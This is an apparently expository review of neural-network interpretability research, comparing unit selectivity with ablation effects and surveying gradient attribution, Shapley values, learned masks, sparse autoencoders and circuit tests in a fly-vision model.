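Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units are the important ones. They set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss on test images increased. The loss, which training minimises, is high when the network gives the right class a low probability. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was close to zero, at 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing others. The researchers concluded that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

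Results were similar with mutual information, which can also be high for units that respond to several classes. The index misses such units, but that can't fully explain the weak relationship.

Zhou and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that a measure averaged over all classes hides what selective units do. They studied AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on that class by 50 points.

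The overall drop is small because it is the average of the drops in all 365 classes, which had equal numbers of test images. An overall drop of 0.2 points means that the class drops add up to about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. A unit that adds 30 points to one class and nothing to the others raises overall accuracy by only 0.08 points, about a sixth as much as a unit that adds half a point to every class.

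Some of the largest drops will be due to chance, because the worst-hit class is picked from hundreds. Suppose that removing a unit changed whether the network was right on 5% of images, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 test images per class, as in Places, the worst of 365 classes would drop by about 5 points by chance. With 50 images per class, as in ImageNet, the worst of 1,000 classes would drop by about 10. Chance can't explain the drops for beds and waterfalls, or the finding that more than half of the units in that AlexNet layer lowered some class by over 10 points. A 10-point drop in one ImageNet class would be much weaker evidence that the class depends on the unit.

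Zhou and colleagues included a control for this problem. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated the result back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. They found the most affected class in the same way as before. The largest drops were smaller than for real units, so the units in these layers aren't arbitrary axes, although Parde and colleagues argued that the units in the final layer of a face network are.

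Removing more selective units also tended to cause larger drops in the worst-hit class. To test whether a unit's responses reveal which class depends on it most, the researchers trained a classifier on units from three copies of the network and tested it on units from two others. Given each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, the classifier identified the worst-hit class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

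They also searched for groups of units, using a stepwise method similar to forward selection. For each class in Places, they removed units from the last convolutional layer one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. They apparently used the same images to choose the units and to measure the loss of accuracy, so some of the difference from random units is selection bias.

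#### Removing selective units to improve a network

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted each of the 4,096 units in two layers of AlexNet and VGG-19. Their index was nearly the same as the one above. The table gives the rank correlation between their index and the increase in loss, alongside the results of Morcos and colleagues. A negative number means that removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage.

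| Study | Network and layer | Correlation between selectivity and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Digit network | 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 network | −0.428 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc6 | −0.43 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc7 | −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc6 | −0.32 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc7 | −0.10 |

Some deletions improved performance. In AlexNet's fc6, this was true of 597 units with above-median selectivity, or 29% of them. The improvements were tiny. In the researchers' example, deleting one highly selective unit reduced the loss by 0.051%.

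Deleting one of these 597 units typically increased the loss on its preferred class and reduced it on the other classes. The researchers had chosen units whose deletion reduced the total loss, so the improvement on other classes was inevitable. The harm to the preferred class is the informative result, and it agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found. When Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once, the network performed best if the remaining units were a mix of more and less selective ones.

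"Non-selective" is a relative term in this study. The median selectivity in fc6 was 0.90, so a typical unit responded 19 times as strongly to its best class as to the others. Even the researchers' example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, a ratio of about six to one.

#### Training against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected that removing units from a finished network can't show whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training. To the usual loss they added a term for the average selectivity *S* of the network's channels:

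loss = classification loss − α*S*.

Training minimises this sum, so a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tried, to about 25% at α = 5. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gained nothing from lower selectivity, but reducing its selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only two points.

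A network could avoid the penalty by spreading each selective response over several channels. To check for this, the researchers looked for the weighted combinations of channels with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. The networks may therefore have kept combinations that respond to particular classes near the output, even though individual channels no longer did.

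These results show that networks can learn to classify images well with units that are much less selective, but an ordinary network may still depend on the selective units it already has.

#### How far the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its effect on overall accuracy, and nothing in the original study contradicts their finding about single classes. The two studies used "important" to mean different things. Leavitt and Morcos asked what a network has to learn, which is a separate question.

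Averaging over classes explains the ImageNet and Places results better than the CIFAR-10 result. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 30 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 3 points, which is easy to detect. Yet Morcos and colleagues reported the strongest negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. This may be partly because the index doesn't account for how active a unit is.

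The studies also disagree about which layers show the effect. Kanda and colleagues found the negative relationship in fc6, near the output. They report that in the earlier study it came mainly from layers near the input and was absent in higher ones, and they suggest that differences in architecture or training are responsible.

Redundancy may also have weakened the single-unit tests. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues found the same weak relationship when they removed single units, but when they removed many units cumulatively, they found evidence that selectivity is beneficial.

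### Removing every unit that prefers a category

Prince and colleagues removed whole groups of units at once. Their network had not been trained to classify images, so they first trained a linear readout on its last hidden layer to sort images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A penalty on the weights pushed 85.4% of them close to zero, so each class depended on relatively few units. The correct class was among the readout's top five predictions for 61.5% of images. They then set all the face-selective units in seven layers to zero, left the readout unchanged, and measured the loss in accuracy for every class. They did the same for the body, scene and word units.

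| Units removed | Classes that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Several dog breeds, seat belts, cradles |
| Body-selective | Animals, articles of clothing |
| Scene-selective | Certain places, large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, padlocks, wallets, dust jackets |

ImageNet has no face class, so the experiment couldn't test whether the face units are necessary for recognising faces. It showed that the readout relied on these units to recognise dogs, and objects such as seat belts that often appear with people. A unit is called a "face unit" because of how it responded in the localizer, but it can also be useful for quite different tasks.

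Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes that it affected most. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on those classes by 2.4 points. The researchers used half of the test images to choose the classes and the other half to measure the drops, which prevents chance from inflating the figures. But they chose the classes because face units mattered for them, so some contrast with the scene units was likely.

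The losses across all 1,000 classes are better evidence that the deficits are separate. Their correlation was −0.21 between the face and scene ablations and averaged 0.02 over all pairs, whereas it would be strongly positive if every ablation hurt the same fragile classes. Removing the same number of random units from each layer didn't hurt particular classes more than others. This control shows that it matters which units are removed, but the random units weren't matched for activity, so it doesn't show whether the units' preference or their activity is responsible.

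Classes that activated a group of units more strongly before the ablation tended to lose more accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. Prince and colleagues took this as evidence that highly active units have a functional role. The method itself produces part of this relationship because, as in the experiment by Hayne and colleagues, setting a nearly inactive unit to zero changes almost nothing.

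Refitting the readout might have restored some of the lost accuracy. The researchers did repeat the experiment with a readout without the weight penalty and found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on forcing each class to use few units.

#### Units that prefer one person

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) give an example of one group of selective units making up for the loss of another in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*. They showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a VGG-16 network trained to recognise faces, and looked for units whose response depended on the person. Some responded especially strongly to one person and others to several. Readouts from units whose response didn't depend on the person could not distinguish the celebrities.

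The researchers then removed the two selective groups separately. Without the single-person units, the network's features still distinguished people well, and performance fell about as much as it did after removing a random 10% of all units. Removing the units that responded to several people reduced performance even less. Both groups were highly informative, but neither was necessary while the other remained.

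### Ranking filters by the damage they do

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) chose units by their effect on performance instead of by their preferences. They trained a VGG-16 network on two tasks at once, recognising 1,714 people and naming 423 kinds of object. They then ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by how much removing them impaired each task, and took the top 20% for each, or about 100 of the layer's 512 filters.

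Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, report the effect of removing each set on its own task:

| Task | Accuracy of the intact network | Accuracy without the task's own filters | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising people | 92.54% | 30.45% | 67% |
| Naming objects | 52.34% | 21.19% | 60% |

The reported loss for faces is 59.8 points, but the two accuracies differ by 62.1 points. Accuracy on both tasks remained far above chance, so the other 80% of the layer still carried information that the unchanged later layers could use.

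Removing a set of filters should greatly reduce performance on its own task, because the filters were chosen for how much their removal damages that task. The important evidence is the effect on the other task. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, describe the face filters as a distinct set whose removal selectively impairs face recognition. The original study also found varying degrees of separation between other visual categories.

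Miao and Dobs then retrained the network with some of its filters missing. When they retrained it on faces, or on both tasks, face recognition returned to its original level or better, even if the face filters stayed at zero throughout. The network also recovered when both sets of filters were missing. Face recognition stayed impaired only when they retrained the network without the face task.

Since retraining can create new ways to do a task, the recovery doesn't show that the other filters already held the information.

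The researchers also tested whether the network had reused its object filters for faces after losing its face filters. When they retrained the network without the face filters, removing the object filters harmed object naming about as much as in the original network. They concluded that the network hadn't reused them. A more direct test would be to remove the object filters and measure face recognition.

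### Do selectivity measures find the same filters?

Lado and Dobs used the same two-task network to test whether a localizer would have found the filters that matter for faces. They compared four measures of face selectivity:

- An index like the one above, which requires roughly twice as strong a response to faces as to other pictures.
- *d*′, the difference between the average responses divided by their typical spread.
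- The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the responses instead of their averages.
- A series of t-tests like those used by Prince and colleagues.

The measures disagreed even about how many units were selective. When the researchers treated every position in a channel's map as a separate unit, the index classed up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while the other measures classed at most 3%. When they summarised each channel by one number, *d*′ gave the highest proportion, up to 35%. Averaging over the map gave fewer selective channels than taking the maximum. A statement such as "5% of the units are face-selective" therefore means little unless the measure and the pooling method are also reported.

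They then compared each measure's ranking of the filters in the last convolutional layer with the ranking by ablation damage. The index came closest, with a correlation of −0.29, but this accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. (The sign is probably negative because rank 1 stands for the strongest effect.) The rankings from *d*′ and the two tests resembled one another but not the ranking by damage.

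The weak agreement may come from the ablation ranking rather than the selectivity measures, because removing filters one at a time gives unreliable rankings when filters are redundant. Ranking the filters by damage on two separate sets of face images would show how consistent the ablation ranking is.

The researchers also used each of the four measures to pick 96 face-selective filters, then trained a linear readout on each set to tell 100 people apart. All four sets gave very similar accuracy, and Lado and Dobs inferred that the measures capture comparable amounts of task-relevant information. But in the face network that Parde and colleagues studied, nearly any 16 units could identify people well. Without a comparison with 96 random filters, the similar scores may show only that information about identity is widespread in the layer.

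### Face and scene units in newer self-supervised models

In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) applied a stricter localizer to eight ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels. A face unit had to respond more to faces than to both scenes and objects, with *p* below 0.001 in each comparison. Janini and Cichy then checked the selected units' average response to two other sets of pictures, one in colour and one in black and white. In the last of the four layers they examined, an average of 3.6% of the units preferred faces and 3.2% preferred scenes, and these preferences held in both sets. The preferences did not hold in both sets in earlier layers or in an untrained network.

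The researchers also compared these units with brain scans of 32 people looking at 40 kinds of picture, including curved and angular textures, large and small objects, and various faces and scenes. Across the 40 kinds, the average response of the face units correlated at 0.73 with that of the fusiform face area, and the average response of the scene units correlated at 0.93 with that of the parahippocampal place area. Without the pictures of each region's preferred category, the correlations were still 0.59 and 0.83. The face units, like the fusiform face area, preferred curved textures and objects to angular ones, and the scene units had the opposite preference.

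This is good evidence that the networks developed units with brain-like preferences without being taught the categories. It concerns how the units respond, so it can't show which tasks depend on them.

The localizer's failure in earlier layers also raises a doubt about the ablations by Prince and colleagues, who removed selective units from both early and late layers. Some of the early units might not have preferred faces in another set of pictures. But the main pattern didn't depend on the early layers. When they removed only the face units in a single late layer, the classes that had activated those units most were still impaired most, with a correlation of −0.60.

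## Gradients, Shapley values, learned masks and sparse autoencoders

Ranking units by ablation requires running the network separately for each unit, and it gives low scores to units that have substitutes. Other methods estimate the same effects with less computation, average them over many sets of units, or replace the units with learned directions before choosing among them. Their results often differ from those of forward selection and from one another, even when every calculation is correct.

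A network with a backup unit shows why. Suppose units 1 and 2 both have the value 1 on some image, and the score for the right class is the smaller of *h*(1) + *h*(2) and 1. Either unit alone gives the full score of 1, so removing one doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it to 0. Forward selection adds one unit, reaches the full score and stops.

### Gradients

The gradient of a score *M* with respect to a unit's activation *h*(*c*) is the rate at which *M* changes as the activation changes. Replacing *h*(*c*) with another value *v* therefore changes *M* by approximately

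(*v* − *h*(*c*)) × ∂*M*/∂*h*(*c*).

When *v* is zero, the size of this estimate is the gradient times the activation. One forward pass gives all the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the method scores every unit at once. If *v* comes from another image, researchers call the method attribution patching. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* used it to score all the attention heads that might drive a feature, with two forward passes and one backward pass.

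The estimate is exact for a class score in the final layer, where the gradient is the readout weight *w*(*k*, *c*). In earlier layers it can be badly wrong, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose unit 1 has the value 2 and unit 2 has the value 0. A small change in unit 1 leaves the score at its limit of 1, so the gradient is zero, but removing the unit lowers the score to 0.

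Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the replacement values to the real ones:

IG(*c*) = (*h*(*c*) − *v*(*c*)) × average of ∂*M*/∂*h*(*c*) at *v* + α(*h* − *v*), for α from 0 to 1.

For the unit with the value 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from zero and 0 on the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the unit's value gives the correct effect, 1. This takes one forward and one backward pass for each point on the path, and 20 points is typical.

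When both units are 1, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5, while ablation gives each 0. Integrated gradients scores add up to the effect of replacing all the units together, so that effect is divided among the copies. Ablation measures the effect of removing one unit while the others remain.

Both gradient methods keep the later layers and the readout fixed, so they estimate whether a unit is necessary for that readout. Neither rescores the remaining units after choosing one. The top *k* units can therefore include many copies of the same unit, whereas forward selection would choose one copy and then different units.

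### Shapley values for units

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For units, it is the average gain from adding a unit, taken over every order in which one could add them all:

φ(*c*) = average over all orders of [*V*(*S* with *c*) − *V*(*S*)].

Here *S* is the set of units that come before *c* in the order, and *V*(*S*) is the performance with only those units active. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit that never affects performance gets zero. In the backup example, whichever unit comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

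The values depend heavily on whether the readout is refitted for each set. The table gives them for the three-unit example, where *A* = *s* + *n*, *B* = *n*, *C* = *s* + *m*, and performance is *R*².

| Unit | Refitted readout | Fixed readout, *A* − *B* |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.41 | 1 |
| *B* | 0.28 | 0 |
| *C* | 0.31 | 0 |

With a refitted readout, the top two units are *A* and *C*, the same wrong pair that forward selection chooses. *B* ranks last because it helps only when *A* is already present. With the fixed readout, adding *B* to *A* raises *R*² by 4, but adding *B* to a set without *A* lowers it by 4. The average is therefore zero, even though removing *B* from the full layer would ruin the readout. Averaging over many sets can miss a unit that is essential in the full layer, which is the only set the network uses.

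In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, measuring performance by accuracy on ImageNet. They set removed filters to their mean outputs and left the weights unchanged. An exact calculation would require testing 2¹⁷²¹⁶ sets of filters, so they took random orders, removed the filters one by one, and recorded each drop in accuracy.

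Two shortcuts each made the calculation roughly ten times faster. The first was to stop removing filters once the network performed very badly and count the remaining drops in performance as zero. The second was to stop sampling any filter that was clearly inside or outside the top 100. Because of the first shortcut, the measured drops come from networks that still have most of their filters. In practice, these values are therefore closer to an ablation of the full network than to forward selection, which starts with no filters.

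Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect, but this was a weak control because the random filters weren't matched to the chosen ones by layer or activity. Many of the top filters were in early layers, where a change affects all later layers. The result shows that the unchanged network relies on a few filters, but a retrained one might not need them.

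Ghorbani and Zou also computed Shapley values for single classes, after excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten filters for carousels lowered accuracy on that class to 20%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing the same numbers of filters chosen by neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden units, lowered it to 64% and 40%. The two methods required about the same amount of computation. Removing the top 40 filters for a class left overall accuracy intact, although excluding the generally useful filters beforehand made that likely.

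A unit with a negative Shapley value usually makes performance worse. In a network that classified faces as male or female, Ghorbani and Zou removed filters with strongly negative values on a balanced set of faces. Accuracy on that set rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Ghorbani and Zou apparently used the same faces to choose the filters and to measure the gain, so part of the gain may be selection bias. The removed filters may also have carried useful information that the later layers used badly. Forward selection might have kept some of those filters, because a new readout could have reweighted that information.

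### Masks trained by gradient descent

A mask assigns each part of a network a 1 to keep it or a 0 to remove it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a separate mask for each task while keeping the network's weights frozen. They masked individual weights, but the same method works for units.

Gradient descent can't adjust a choice between 0 and 1 directly, so the method gives each weight a number *l* and keeps the weight with probability σ(*l*) = 1/(1 + e^−*l*). Training goes through these steps:

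1. Start with every probability at 0.9, so that the network is nearly complete.
2. For each weight, compute *s* = σ((*l* + noise)/τ), where the constant τ controls how sharply *s* moves towards 0 or 1.
3. Keep the weight if *s* is above 0.5, run the masked network, and measure the task loss plus α times the sum of all the *l*.
4. Adjust each *l* by gradient descent, using the gradient of the smooth value *s* in place of the 0 or 1.
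5. After training, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

Learning a mask takes one training run per task, and the compute required grows much more slowly with the number of units than it does for forward selection. The experimenter controls the size of the set only indirectly, through α. Because the mask starts with nearly all units present, training can find combinations that forward selection misses. In the three-unit example with the fixed readout, removing *A* or *B* would cause large errors and removing *C* would cause none, so a suitable penalty should leave *A* and *B*. The result is harder to predict for redundant units. If several copies share a readout weight, dropping one weakens the signal slightly, and α determines whether the mask keeps one copy, several or all.

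In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The masks for the two pairs shared few weights, even though both tasks required the same operation. In a feedforward network, keeping only the weights in the first pair's mask gave 100% accuracy on the first pair and 1% on the second, which is chance. Removing those weights instead gave 20% accuracy on the first pair and 94% on the second. The network had learned addition separately for each pair, so the overlap between the masks depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the tasks.

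They found a similar separation in convolutional image classifiers, where removing the weights for one class sharply reduced accuracy on that class.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, studied how training affects such modules. They didn't train their masks. They scored each weight *q* for each task *r* by how much removing it changed that task's output,

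score(*r*, *q*) = average over inputs of |*f*(*r*) − *f*(*r*, without *q*)|²,

where *f*(*r*) is the list of outputs for the task, and kept roughly the top quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any with almost no effect. A cheaper version replaced the removal with a gradient estimate.

Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units and learned five arithmetic tasks at once, such as *a* + *b* and *ab*. In one version, the inputs were pairs of handwritten digits. When the researchers kept only one task's weights, without retraining, the network stayed fairly accurate on that task and did worse on the others. The separation may be larger than it looks, because they measured accuracy as the share of correct binary digits in the answer, and random guessing gets about half of those right.

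An L1 penalty during training made the modules much clearer. Without it, keeping about a quarter of the weights preserved each task only partly, whereas networks trained with a strong penalty kept nearly all of their original accuracy with far fewer weights. The penalty also raised the median concentration of each weight's importance on a single task from 0.277 to 0.883 in the deepest hidden layer, while the first layer stayed mostly shared across tasks.

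A penalty on squared weights produced larger and less specialised sets than an L1 penalty. Vision networks usually train with a squared penalty, so they may not separate tasks as neatly. The networks in this study were also tiny, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring weights one at a time can miss redundant pathways.

### Sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder are learned directions, and there are usually more of them than there are units. The experimenter can rank them by any of the methods above, or run forward selection on them. Exact copies of a unit always vary together, so one feature can represent all of them. A task that depends on a single direction spread over hundreds of units may also need only one feature.

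Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last stage gives 768 activations at each of 49 positions in the image. For the list of activations *x* at one position, the autoencoder computes 8,192 features *z* and uses them to reconstruct *x*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*(enc) *x* + *b*(enc))

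*x̂* = *W*(dec) *z* + *b*(dec).

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the mean squared difference between *x* and *x̂* plus 0.01 times the mean of |*z*|.

Sharma chose eight features that seemed to correspond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cockpits and biplane struts. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 places in the test images where it was most active and set the feature to zero at all 49 positions in that image. None of the predictions changed, but the score for the correct class fell by 0.098 on average, compared with almost nothing for random features.

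Blurring the image around the same places had a much larger effect. Blurring a region of 3 × 3 positions changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for random regions. Sharma concluded that the features mark parts of the image that matter, but that no single feature is decisive. The larger effect is unsurprising, because the blurred region covers up to nine of the 49 positions and blurring affects every feature there. Random regions may also have contained more background and less aircraft.

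The autoencoder may explain part of the weak effect. It reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations, which is unusually high for a sparse code. If many features were active at once, each would have carried little of the information. Removing groups of related features would better test whether the network depends on what they represent.

In the study of multimodal models, single features mattered much more. On PaliGemma 2, removing any one of ten chosen features lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 12.3 points, while removing random features from the same layers lowered it by 0.5. On LLaVA-MORE, removing a chosen feature lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points, while removing a feature that was merely active on spatial questions raised it by an average of 0.2. But the selection rule wasn't the only difference between those two sets of features, because they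 came from different autoencoders. One autoencoder had started from an autoencoder for the language model before it learned to handle images, and the other from random values.

The full rule kept features that had changed direction during training on images, responded to images, and were more active on spatial questions than on others. The features also had to stay active when a neutral prompt replaced the question, which excluded those that responded only to spatial words. When features were chosen without this last check, removing them lowered PaliGemma 2's score by just 1.0 point.

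Some of the gap between chosen and random features may come from selection bias. About 1,400 features passed the rule, and the paper lists the top ten in order of the damage they did. If the researchers also picked them by that damage, a fair control would be the ten most damaging of 1,400 random features. In a separate test on unsafe requests, removing a candidate feature lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 9.7 points on average, but removing the best feature in each of six categories lowered it by 18 to 28 points, which suggests how much selection could matter.

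The intervention was also broader than Sharma's because it projected each feature's direction out of every layer of the language model at all text positions, so later layers couldn't restore it. This tests whether the model needs the direction anywhere, rather than whether it needs one feature in one layer.

#### Other ways to learn the directions

*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) learns the directions without an autoencoder. It alternates between describing each image's activations with a few directions and improving those directions. The first step uses matching pursuit, a simpler relative of orthogonal matching pursuit. Matching pursuit repeatedly finds the direction *d* that best matches the residual *r* and replaces *r* with *r* − (*r* · *d*)*d*. This resembles forward selection, except that the goal is to reproduce the activations instead of doing a task.

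They compared their method with the autoencoder on DINOv2, using 4,096 directions with 32 active for each image. Their method explained slightly more of the variance, 81.7% against 79.4%, but a readout from the single best feature was more accurate with the autoencoder, at 93.2% against 89.3%. The number of features a task seems to need therefore depends on the method used to learn them.

Nor is there a guarantee that either method finds the network's true directions. Valentin and colleagues cite a theorem that matching pursuit's orthogonal version recovers the right directions if their number per image, *k*, satisfies

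*k* < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

where μ is the largest cosine between any two directions in the collection. For 4,096 directions in a layer of 768 units, μ can't be lower than about 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active directions per image. It also assumes that one already knows the collection of directions. Recovery may succeed beyond this limit, but the theorem can't vouch for the 32 used here.

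### Splitting CLIP's units by attention head

One can also divide units into smaller parts without learning anything new. CLIP's ResNet doesn't average its last feature maps over the image. It combines the positions with several attention heads, each of which weights them differently. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, used this structure to write the network's output as a sum of contributions from pairs of units and heads:

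*r*(*n*, *h*) = [sum over positions *i* of *a*(*h*, *i*) *z*(*i*, *n*)] × *W*(*h*, *n*).

Here *a*(*h*, *i*) is the weight that head *h* gives to position *i*, *z*(*i*, *n*) is the activation of unit *n* at position *i*, and *W*(*h*, *n*) is a fixed list of output weights. One pass per image gives all the contributions.

When Bu and Gandelsman represented each pair by a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7%. With one direction per unit, it fell to 66.9%. The first result follows from the formula, because the part in brackets is a single number and *W*(*h*, *n*) doesn't change between images. A unit's total contribution combines a different direction from each head, so one direction can't represent it fully.

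They then ranked the pairs by the size of their contributions, kept the top 20%, and replaced the others with their means. Accuracy fell by only about five points. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave almost 38 points more accuracy than keeping the top 10% of whole units. But a unit stays in use if even one of its pairs is kept, so 20% of the pairs may involve most of the units. Also, the ranking measures the size of a contribution, not its value for the task, so a large contribution that is the same for every class would rank highly.

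The pairs can be more specific than the units. Unit 624 responded most to butterflies, while its pair with head 21 responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. A selection method that works with whole units can't separate these roles.

### Comparing the methods in a model of fly vision

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared gradient estimates, true ablation effects and greedy selection in flyvis, a network that models the part of a fruit fly's brain that processes vision. Its wiring between 64 cell types follows a map of real neurons, and its remaining parameters were trained so that a decoder could estimate motion in film clips. The network has 604 connections, few enough to test every one, and each represents all the contacts from one cell type to another.

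Dhawan used ten trained versions of the network and two moving striped patterns. The second pattern swapped its light and dark stripes at every step, which reversed the motion that the decoder reported. If *M* is the strength of the decoded motion, the effect of connection *j* is

effect(*j*) = (*M* − *M* without *j*) / *M*.

Dhawan measured this for every connection by replacing its current with zero, with its mean on clips with motion in other directions, or with its current for the other pattern.

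The gradient estimates came from integrated gradients and edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to connections instead of units. For replacement with a mean, the second method estimates the effect before dividing by *M* as

*w*(*j*) × ∂*M*/∂*w*(*j*) − (∂*M*/∂*x*) · *r*(*j*),

where *w*(*j*) is the connection's strength, *x* is the input to the cells, and *r*(*j*) is the replacement current. The first term estimates the loss from removing the connection, and the second accounts for the current put in its place. The table shows how well the estimates matched the true effects, including cases where the estimate assumed the wrong replacement.

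| Method | Replacement assumed | Replacement used | Rank correlation, first pattern | Rank correlation, second pattern | Share of the true top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 50.0% |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 48.5% |
| Edge attribution patching | Mean | Mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 65.5% |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 47.3% |
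| Integrated gradients | Zero | Mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | Mean | Mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 50.5% |

Assuming the wrong replacement ruined the overall ranking of connections but did less harm to the list of the most important ones. Even the best estimate found only about 13 of the top 20.

Edge attribution patching matched the true effects better than integrated gradients did, and it needs far less computation. This is probably because integrated gradients scaled all 604 connections up from zero together, while the true effects came from removing one connection from an intact network. As in the backup example, these two procedures can give different results even when both are calculated correctly.

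#### Keeping only the selected connections

Dhawan next tested whether a set of connections could do the task alone. The test set all the other connections to zero, left the decoder unchanged, and used eight clips of moving stripes. A clip counted as reproduced if it met three conditions:

- The decoded direction was within 45 degrees of the intact network's.
- The decoded motion was between half and twice as strong.
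- Overall activity stayed below five times its normal level.

A set passed if it reproduced at least six of the eight clips.

The greedy search added whichever connection most increased the number of reproduced clips. It chose from up to 200 connections that had large effects when removed one at a time. No set of up to 60 connections passed in any of the ten networks.

Taking connections in order of their true single effects required a median of 320 out of 604, so even perfect knowledge of single effects doesn't identify a small sufficient set. The ranking from integrated gradients also required 320. Edge attribution patching gave the estimates that best matched the true effects, but its ranking required all 604.

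The greedy search's failure doesn't show that the networks need more than 60 connections. A signal has to travel through an unbroken chain from the eye to the decoder, so the first few connections may not raise the score until the rest of the chain is in place. The score also takes only whole values from 0 to 8. Candidates can therefore tie for many steps in a row, leaving the search no basis for choosing the right one, much as it has no basis for choosing *B* until *A* is in the set.

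A second experiment supports this explanation. It tested whether at least six of eight types of motion-sensitive cell kept their preferred directions and enough of their selectivity for them. Starting from a core of 184 connections, Dhawan added whole cell types, each with all its outgoing connections. Six of the ten networks passed the test after four to nine additions. Dhawan then removed the added connections one at a time and found that 13 to 31 of them were enough. A forward search that added single connections, apparently to the same core, did not pass the test in any of the ten networks within 60 additions. In six of them, it missed a sufficient set that was within this limit.

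This second test was lenient because it put no limit on how strongly the cells responded. When Dhawan also required the difference between responses to preferred and opposite motion to stay between half and twice its original size, only two of the six cell-type sets still passed.

The replacement value could also make a set look sufficient when it wasn't. When Dhawan replaced the missing currents with their means on the same clip, the greedy search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those sets contained any path from the eye to the decoder. The means differed from clip to clip, so they contained information about the motion.

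#### Why a new readout is a different test

Forward selection with a new readout uses activations that the intact network has already computed. A chosen unit may depend on thousands of others in earlier layers, all of which stay in place. Dhawan's test instead requires the chosen connections to carry out the computation from the image onwards, and the decoder keeps the weights it learned when the network was intact.

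The choice of readout alone can change the result. For *A* and *C* in the three-unit example, *R*² is 0.556 with a new readout and −3 with the old one. In the final layer, any set that works with the old readout should also work with a new one, because training could recover the old weights, but the reverse is often false.

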